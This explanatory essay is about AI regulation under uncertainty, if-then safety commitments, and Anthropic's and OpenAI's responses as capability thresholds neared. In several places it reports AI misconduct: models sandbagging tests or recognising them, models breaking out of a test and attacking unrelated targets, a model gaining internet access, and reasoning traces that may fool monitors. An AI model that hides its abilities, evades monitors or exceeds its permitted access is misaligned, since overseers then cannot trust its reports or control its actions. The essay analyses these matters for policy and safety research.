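Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* also explains why precaution is unlikely to emerge by itself in a competitive economy. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedies are a tax on use, set separately for each sector, or a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bars high-risk ones until a set date. The Cato Institute uses "sandbox" to mean nearly the opposite, a scheme that shields companies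 from some liability while they try out AI products. Both schemes allow learning from limited use, but only Acemoglu and Lensman's keeps the technology out of high-risk sectors in the meantime.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the case for waiting depends on getting a warning. Suppose an AI danger is real with probability p and would do harm worth 1,000 if nobody acted. Strict rules cost 20. They remove 80% of the harm if a government adopts them now, but only 40% if it adopts them after a warning, because officials have to improvise. If the government has already spent 2 on preparation, the late rules also remove 80%. When the danger is real, a warning comes in time with probability w. Without a warning, a government that is waiting does nothing.

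The expected costs are:

- acting now: 20 + 200p
- prepared waiting: 2 + p(1,000 − 780w)
- unprepared waiting: p(1,000 − 380w)

After a warning, a prepared government's rules prevent 800 of harm and cost 20, a net saving of 780. An unprepared government's rules prevent 400 at the same cost, a net saving of 380. The table shows the results when p is 10%.

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Acting now | Prepared waiting | Unprepared waiting |
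|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 102 | 100 |
| 50% | 40 | 63 | 81 |
| 80% | 40 | 39.6 | 69.6 |
| 100% | 40 | 24 | 62 |

Prepared waiting has an expected loss of 102 − 78w, where w is the chance of a warning, so it beats acting now only if that chance is above about 79%. A chance that high is hard to count on, since a capable system might hide its abilities or the first serious failure might be the catastrophe. Unprepared waiting is worse than acting now even when a warning is certain, because its expected loss is at least 62.

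When p is 1%, the answer is reversed. Acting now costs 22, while waiting costs between 4.2 and 12, so waiting is better whatever the chance of a warning. Option value has little to do with this result, because at such a low probability the rules would cost 20 to prevent an expected 8 of harm, and even never acting would be better than acting now.

If the chance of a warning is 50%, prepared waiting is the better choice only when p is below about 4.4%. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore be disagreeing about how likely the danger is. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put the existential risk at about 10%, while a sceptic might say 1% or less. Preparation is much less controversial, since it is worthwhile whenever p times w exceeds 0.5%. Someone who thinks the danger is 10% likely should therefore prepare even if the chance of a warning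 is only 6%.

The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out at least three things that matter.

A government may impose the rules after a false alarm. If there is a 20% chance of this when AI is safe, the expected loss from waiting rises by 3.6 at p = 10%. Prepared waiting is then the better choice only if the chance of a true warning is above about 84%.

The example assumes that a warning does no harm, but a warning shot may kill people. If it does a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe (100 in the example's units), waiting is the better choice only if the chance of a warning exceeds about 91%.

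**Mistaken rules.** This omission favours acting now, because rules written before legislators understand the danger may do nothing about it. If early rules have a probability m of being useless, acting now costs 40 + 80m at p = 10%. If there is a 50% chance of a warning, and the warning would show legislators exactly what to do, waiting costs less when m is above about 29%.

The last figure is the exercise's best support for wait-and-see regulation. Three in ten early rules about a poorly understood technology could plausibly miss their target. But legislators may draw the wrong lesson from a warning, as happened after the Challenger accident, so late rules can be useless too. A government that acts early can also correct its rules when a warning comes, which the example does not allow for.

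### Acting without a probability

The example needs a value for p, and some critics of AI regulation deny that anyone can supply one. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities for this kind of risk are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. They conclude that governments should not commit to policies based on such estimates.

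Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, such as pandemics and genetic modification. When a technology carries a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example above, the worst outcome of acting now is a cost of 220, compared with 1,000 or slightly more after waiting. Maximin therefore favours acting now whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

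A rule that ignores probability would justify spending heavily against any disaster someone can imagine. Tokson avoids this by requiring that the risk be more than trivial, but a government then needs at least a rough estimate of the probability to know whether the rule applies.

Tokson thinks the overall probability can be roughly estimated by multiplying three separate estimates: how likely developers are to build AI more capable than people, how likely they are to fail to align it with human goals, and how likely a displaced species is to die out. Each has some precedent, so the result is not arbitrary. But if each of the three could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the product runs from under 1% to just over 50%. In the worked example, waiting is clearly right at one end of that range and nearly always wrong at the other.

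### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, the debate over regulating AI under uncertainty turned to how much evidence of danger regulation should require. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Several members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, writing that there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, published an online article arguing that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks addressed by "highly committal" policy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also once wanted stronger evidence of danger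 before stricter rules.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the main reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

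Casper and colleagues give several reasons to think the evidence will not arrive by itself. After the Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind the chatbot's behaviour. Companies also have a legal motive not to write dangers down. One guide for businesses warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may be supplying evidence for a future lawsuit. Some industries have also demanded more research to delay rules. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

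Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures, nearly all of which require developers to record or disclose something. Developers would register their most advanced systems with the government, assess the risks and have outsiders do the same, document how they could shut a system down, and report serious incidents. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to keep up with best practice. Casper and colleagues also compared seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The European Union had nine of the measures fully in place and five in part. Britain and the United States each had only one, a government AI institute, although California and New York have since passed transparency laws.

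Bommasani and nineteen co-authors returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025, and by then their position was close to their critics'. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not stop governments from acting. He acknowledged that people had used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. The group wants companies to be more open about how they reduce risks, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also wants governments to help scientists reach a consensus, which Casper and colleagues say less about. On outside testing before release, Bommasani spoke of giving companies incentives, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it, a difference that matters if companies have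 reasons to keep bad results to themselves.

Critics say process rules are burdensome. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. This answer works less well for smaller companies, and Rinehart's example from Texas shows that documentation can become a heavy burden when it is required of every company for every use. Casper and colleagues would limit most duties to the most advanced systems, identified by cost or computing power, which they accept are poor measures of danger. But if a threshold is wrong, a process rule makes some company do unnecessary paperwork, whereas a substantive rule might keep a useful product off the market. That seems a good answer to the complaint about thresholds in Lawfare, at least for process rules.

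A second worry is that disclosure is the first step towards stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers that they were needed, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. They are right in principle, but they may be too confident about how this would work, since officials can misread a report as easily as an incident. Companies might also comply by writing long documents that reveal little. Outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers are therefore probably the most valuable items on the list, because they depend least on what a company chooses to write about itself.

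Suppose, in the worked example, that mandatory testing and incident reporting produced enough evidence to raise the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 80%. At p = 10%, the expected cost of prepared waiting would fall by about 23, which is more than the strict rules cost. At p = 1%, it would fall by just over 2, still enough to justify a low-cost reporting rule. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten could therefore both support such a rule, as long as it works and its cost is low.

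Neither group says how much evidence would justify a substantive rule. Process rules could give a regulator many test results and incident reports, and legislators could still ask for more unless they had said beforehand which findings would make them act.

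## How if-then commitments work

An if-then commitment states beforehand which finding will oblige someone to act. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and set it out most fully in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. He calls the ability that triggers a commitment a "tripwire capability". The first paper takes the weapons danger described earlier and follows it from start to finish.

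### The parts of a commitment

An if-then commitment starts with a description of a dangerous capability, precise enough for two people to agree on whether a model has it. In the Carnegie Endowment paper's example, the would-be attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model has the capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The paper does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but it offers the toll of past pandemics as a guide.

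Developers then need a test that doesn't involve making the weapon itself. They might ask volunteers to attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of the AI and advise novices by text message. This shows where in the process advice helps most, and the transcripts can supply questions for quick automated tests. The cheapest method, and the most common in 2024, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly probably can't coach a novice, but a good score doesn't show that it can.

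Because these tests are easier than the real task, a commitment can take effect before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's original 2023 policy put numbers on this safety margin. The company would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests so that a model that only just reached the threshold would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly missed the threshold at one check would have four times the effective compute at the next, and would still need 1.5 times that amount to become dangerous.

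How long the safety margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold margin would last about nine months and a 1.5-fold margin about two. That is enough time to finish testing and stop, but probably not to invent a new safeguard, so work on safeguards has to start well before the trigger.

The weapons example requires two safeguards, one against users who try to extract the advice and one against thieves who try to copy the model's weights. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use another AI to watch for them, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. A "red team" then tries to get the advice anyway, and approves the safeguard only if these attempts fail. Security for the weights is harder to judge, since a single weak point can let a thief past all the other protections. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both drew on guidelines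 from RAND, a US research institute, that describe the protection needed against different kinds of attacker.

If the safeguards are not ready, the developer needs a fallback, which is usually a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clear version from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. If G42 cannot put the necessary protections against misuse in place, it must restrict deployment. If it cannot secure the model, it must pause further capability development, presumably because thieves can steal even an unreleased model. Once a model reaches a threshold, G42 must also define a higher one. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a wider fallback, in which other developers learn of the dangerous capability and pause related work too. All of them resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

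Finally, somebody has to check that the developer runs the tests properly, interprets the results fairly and installs the safeguards. In 2024 developers mostly did this checking themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to share results with their boards and said they intended to bring in outside auditors. Karnofsky thought the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on qualified auditors and on regulation.

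### A trigger that comes before the harm

The trigger in this example is a measurement, so it can occur before anyone is hurt. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that ideally nobody will ever have evidence from a real catastrophe.

The test then provides the warning that wait-and-see regulation would have to get from events. In the earlier worked example, where the danger is 10% likely, prepared waiting is better than acting now only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 79%. If a test is a commitment's only source of warning, it would therefore need to catch a dangerous model about four times in five.

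Karnofsky does not recommend if-then commitments for every risk. Some harms build up through many small incidents, and it may be better to notice those and react. Developers can also only test for dangers that somebody has thought of, but Karnofsky argues that some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many dangers, including some that nobody has foreseen.

### Karnofsky's six tripwires

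The companies that published the first thresholds did not explain how they had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria for choosing thresholds and six candidates. He looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and had a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult to put in place, because developers can adopt easy ones now. He left out dangers that society could contain once it saw them. If AI made fraud easier, for example, banks might improve their fraud detection before the losses grew too large.

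| Tripwire capability | A demanding test | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching a novice through making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs try safe tasks that are equally difficult | Stop users from extracting the advice, and secure the weights |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to the level of a top team in 2023 | People with some expertise try safe tasks that usually need leading experts | The same, but strong enough to resist attackers with state support |
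| Raising such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber experts try difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part | Find out whether the model helps attackers or defenders more before deploying it widely |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Security researchers see how much faster they work with the model | Similar to the above |
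| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Experiments compare the cost of changing a vote with that of ordinary campaigning | Review the effects, then either restrict this use or open it to everyone |
| Doing the work of a leading AI research team at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Models attempt real research tasks, and developers track the pace of progress | Very strong security, a plan for detecting AI that seeks power, and government oversight |

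The case for expensive safeguards is stronger for some of the six tripwires than for others. Karnofsky accepts that it is probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires. A pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, while NotPetya, a major cyberattack in 2017, cost about $10 billion. The AI research tripwire is the broadest, because a sudden acceleration in research could bring on the other dangers before anyone had prepared for them. Karnofsky estimated that the top research teams had at most a few hundred people each, and that a model able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers.

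Karnofsky presents the list as a sketch and says further analysis might shorten or extend it. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

### Agreement now, and time to prepare

Supporters claim two main advantages for if-then commitments. The first is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky called such policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who did not share his views. There was some sign of such agreement in 2024, when academics calling for evidence-based policy asked for a blueprint that matched possible conditions, such as a specific capability, to policy responses. Transformer noted that this closely resembled an if-then commitment.

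People who agree on a commitment may later disagree about whether its condition has been met, because sceptics will want proof that the model is dangerous, while worried people will want proof that it is safe. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, came to think he had underestimated this problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons advice was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act.

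The agreement is therefore strongest on testing and planning, which cost relatively little, and weakest on an expensive pause. Karnofsky concedes that people who think the danger is huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough.

The other advantage is time to build safeguards. A company that expects a dangerous capability in three years can work backwards to decide whom to hire and what to build. *RSPs are pauses done right* adds that a pause would push resources towards safety. In its scenario, a company that is barred from building larger models until researchers can explain how the current ones work would move resources into that research.

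If-then commitments work best for safeguards that engineers have some idea how to build. From his work on Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky concluded that a target motivates people when it is ambitious but achievable. When a required safeguard looked out of reach, people felt less urgency. RAND's guidelines state that security against the best-resourced states is not currently possible, and a company cannot achieve it in three years by planning for it. A commitment that requires such a safeguard is in effect a promise to pause, possibly for a long time.

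### Vague thresholds

Critics complain that the thresholds are vague. Google DeepMind's first framework referred to a model "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance". Karnofsky argues that the vagueness mattered little while models failed even the easy tests, because they were far from dangerous on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, the result depends on how someone, usually an employee of the developer, interprets the words.

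Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, the model might guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but no remaining practical test could show that. He says the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

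This is a good answer for the weapons example, where the test closely resembles the danger. It is less convincing for the tripwires that depend on AI "dramatically" improving something, because someone has to choose a number. Karnofsky gives example figures in his notes and invites others to adjust them to their own tolerance for risk, so a developer that does not want to stop could adjust them too.

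### What tests can miss

Tests can also miss a model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes an "elicitation gap", in which models that fail a bare test often succeed when testers give them tools and better instructions. Developers can reduce the gap by having skilled people try hard to get the best performance out of a model. Tests can overstate capabilities too, since a model may pass only because it memorised similar problems in training.

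A harder problem is that a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming against its developers. The review objects that, if the model could have been sandbagging, its scores are only a lower bound on its abilities. Relying on them assumes that the model lacks the ability the tests were meant to rule out.

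To behave differently in a test, a model has to recognise one, and recent models often can. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best. These results do not show that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

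There is less evidence about whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that three models took unsafe actions less often when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test, but that this suspicion did not seem to affect the outcome systematically. Concern about the problem is still widespread, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release.

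Because of these problems, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Developers can widen the safety margin, which helps if testers have failed to bring out a model's full ability, but also causes more false alarms. A wider margin helps much less against sandbagging, because a model that hides its abilities can fail the easy tests too. Developers would then need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as studies of its internal workings. The reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for not including any such evidence.

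### The cost of breaking a promise

A company under competitive pressure will probably keep a promise only if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $1 billion, and outsiders would find out about a breach half the time. If the developer cares only about money, the penalty for a breach must be above $2 billion to deter one.

The penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is mostly damage to the company's reputation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, argue that Anthropic's promise to pause made it riskier for the company to release a model without adequate safeguards, because a breach would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. They still thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the company dropped the promise in February 2026.

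Many supporters of if-then commitments never wanted them to bind a company regardless of what its rivals did, because they feared that careful developers would stop and careless ones would take the lead. METR therefore suggested an "escape clause" that would let a developer continue if others were going ahead with comparably dangerous models and it had exhausted its other options. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. The clause makes the commitment more realistic, but it also gives any developer with one reckless rival a way out.

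A harsher penalty for breaking the promise can also backfire, because the developer usually decides whether the trigger has been met. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. A harsher penalty would increase that pressure unless someone else judged the tests.

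Karnofsky's main reply is that a promise can be useful without being ironclad. If a company has said publicly that a safeguard is necessary, its staff will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of not having it. That is believable for a safeguard that takes a few months of engineering, but embarrassment seems much too weak to make a company give up its position in the market.

### Triggers from 2020

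Another objection is that AI has already met the conditions that people would have set a few years ago. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, imagines a commitment written in 2020. Its triggers include AI appearing deceptive or pretending to share its developers' goals, breaking out of containment in a toy example, and showing some ability to act as an agent. The essay argues that models have now done all of these things, or nearly, and that companies should therefore pause until, at a minimum, safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have fully implemented them.

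People could dispute whether models have met each condition, but according to the essay, a system needs only to look potentially dangerous to justify a pause. One of the conditions is also hard to dispute after the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a real test.

The essay identifies a weakness in if-then commitments, which is that people get used to each new AI ability before the next one arrives, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings. Anyone who writes a trigger today will be tempted to set it just beyond what current models can do, and to raise it when models reach it.

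But the 2020 commitment is imaginary, and its author chose the triggers knowing what later happened. People in 2020 might also have listed signs that have still not appeared. Some triggers would have been too broad, since a model with "some degree" of agency might only do harmless things, such as booking a train ticket. The commitment also lacks the second half of Karnofsky's formula, because it doesn't specify a safeguard that would end the pause. Researchers may not agree on one for years.

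A more practical version would apply to commitments that developers have written. When a developer raises or removes a threshold, it could publish the old one alongside the new one and explain what it has since learned about the danger. Outsiders should be suspicious if the only change is that the developer's models are now close to the old threshold. Karnofsky says that people should judge each revision on its merits, and such an explanation would help them do so.

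### Putting the same structure into law

A law can contain all the parts of an if-then commitment. The legislature or an agency names the capability and requires developers to test for it. The law specifies what must happen if the capability is found, gives an official the power to stop a release, and sets a penalty. Some proposed emergency powers have the same kind of trigger.

People disagree about who should write the commitments. The newsletter Transformer describes three positions: companies could make voluntary promises, governments could require companies to write and keep their own commitments, or governments could write the commitments themselves. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 took the second approach, which Transformer also preferred. The newsletter argued that companies would ignore unenforced promises, but that in 2024 nobody knew enough about dangerous capabilities to fix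 the details in law.

The newsletter also argued that legislators should not wait for a model to cross a tripwire, because a law might take another 24 months, so a safety margin of nine months would be far too short. The law has to be in force before a model crosses the tripwire, even if it requires little until then.

Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for the transparency laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. But Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers are much more willing to require what companies already do, which limits how far a law can go beyond voluntary practice, at least until the politics change.

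A binding law would deal with some of the objections better than a promise. It would apply to every developer in the country, so a careful company would have less to fear from domestic rivals, though not from foreign ones. It could also let independent testers decide whether a model has met the trigger. A law would not make a poor test reliable, however. A trigger fixed in statute could also soon be out of date, so an agency would need the power to revise it.

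If governments wanted to keep the risk low, Karnofsky would now recommend a system inspired by US drug regulation, in which a developer has to make the case that the risk is low but can choose how. A developer in the grey zone could not make that case. If the law required approval before release, as it does for new drugs, the developer would have to wait to release its model even though nobody had proved the model dangerous.

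## What AI companies did when their triggers came close

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. The original policy set out a series of "AI Safety Levels", each with safeguards that Anthropic had to have ready before its models became dangerous enough to need them. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic wrote, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

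This promise required almost nothing of AI companies in 2023, when no model was near a threshold. By May 2025 one was, and over the next eighteen months Anthropic and OpenAI made five decisions that tested if-then commitments.

| Decision | Written trigger | Did it fire? | What the company did | Did its rules require this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model that significantly helps people make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out | Added stronger safeguards | Yes, in effect |
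| Anthropic, February 2026 | Models that improve faster than their safeguards | No | Withdrew the promise to pause | No, but they allowed it |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | A "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks | Possibly | Paused some training and tightened security | Partly |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | None for a general pause | A model had gained limited internet access | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | Not on this scale |
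| Anthropic, November 2026 | None | Anthropic said no incident was involved | Delayed training its next model | No |

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could run. In October 2024, Anthropic had replaced its 2023 rule, under which the result would have depended on tests specified in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. It could no longer do so, and the stronger safeguards took effect without proof that a model had reached the threshold.

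Anthropic had promised to protect against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. It tightened its security and built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The company says it did this at reasonable cost and that the policy led it to develop better safeguards than it otherwise would have.

This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does, but it is the company's assessment of itself. Anthropic might have built the classifiers without the policy, since some other developers added similar ones, although those developers had their own frameworks by then.

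The commitment did less to persuade governments and rivals, because Anthropic was in Karnofsky's "grey zone". Anthropic supported a long laboratory study to find out how much its models helped, but the results were ambiguous.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

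Anthropic added that governments had turned towards growth and competitiveness, and that a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the policy's higher levels. In 2023 it had left those levels largely undefined, expecting to define them later. It could now have made compliance easy by defining them loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's trigger had not fired. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept its existing safeguards but moved harder ones, such as security against thieves with a state's resources, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

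In place of the old promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier internal ones. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. Anthropic also promised to delay its own work if it has a model that can dramatically speed up research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It made the same promise for cases where all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, and said it would match them.

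Neither situation is very likely. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore seldom be sure of a long lead, and a single careless rival would rule out the other situation. The policy does not promise a delay in a close race between careful and careless developers, which is the case that worries most people.

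Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. One critic, commenting on the same piece, recalled that Anthropic's employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and had asked to be held to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer trust AI companies' safety promises at all.

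Karnofsky is right about the text, and the critics are probably right about how people understood it. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression. They still prefer that the company withdrew its promise openly rather than escaping it through a footnote, because using the footnote would have given it a reason to play down the risk of its own models. They add that a pause would have been a convincing alarm, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while the company carries on will not have the same effect.

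### OpenAI at the "Critical" level

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate how much danger a model could pose in several fields, including cyberattacks. The highest rating is Critical. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its rating after safeguards was High or lower. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it had not yet done.

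On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It disclosed this eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the July breach at Hugging Face, it had already stopped its most advanced models from running in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each kind of work resume separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared.

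OpenAI wrote that it had wanted time to meet higher standards and that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. It did not present the pause as a requirement of that framework. Some Astra training continued in research environments that met the new security rules. A strict reader of the 2025 text could object that all development of Astra should have stopped. OpenAI could answer that the finding was preliminary and that the new security rules supplied the specification the text had lacked. Even if that answer is right, OpenAI was setting the standard in the same weeks that it seemed to need one for Astra, when a demanding standard would have been most burdensome.

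OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. OpenAI rates that model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical, so a Critical rating no longer means that development halts. From August, the rating meant the strictest isolation from the internet and other systems, and monitoring whenever the model used tools.

The company also announced that it would rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical. Both explanations can be true, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether the company is correcting the framework or retreating from it.

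The August post did contain one well-designed if-then commitment. Automated monitors now examine the models' activity and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule makes pausing the default. Before the July breach, staff had traced an alert to the models and let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

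The monitors depend partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in this reasoning.

A second pause followed within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This went well beyond the August rule, which would at most have stopped the work that set off the alert. The condition for restarting was much vaguer. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that training would resume "only when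 we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which only OpenAI could judge. During the pause, the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had become more persistent at its tasks and OpenAI was not satisfied that it would stay within its instructions.

By November OpenAI had turned much of this improvisation into rules. The most advanced training now runs without live internet access and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. A model must also pass one review before OpenAI's own staff may use it and another before release. OpenAI had already argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, that it should have to document the safety of each major run before continuing it.

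These triggers are much more precise than "Critical" was. Nobody has to interpret a score to tell whether a model has reached the internet. But they are designed to catch detectable misbehavior, so they are less help in deciding whether a model that has behaved well so far is too capable to train further, which is what the old Critical level was supposed to be for.

### Amodei's change of position

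In January 2026, Amodei thought that stricter regulation should wait for stronger evidence of danger. Lawfare quotes his condition that the search for evidence must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worried more about how slowly politics moves, and compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

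By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the July breach, in which a group of OpenAI's models had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei accepted that the breach was easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable models that were equally misaligned might be able to take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

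In this case, a chief executive took a wait-and-see position and later changed their mind, which sceptics of waiting often say will not happen. But in January the chief executive had not said what finding would be enough, and another with the same view might have found an almost harmless breach reassuring.

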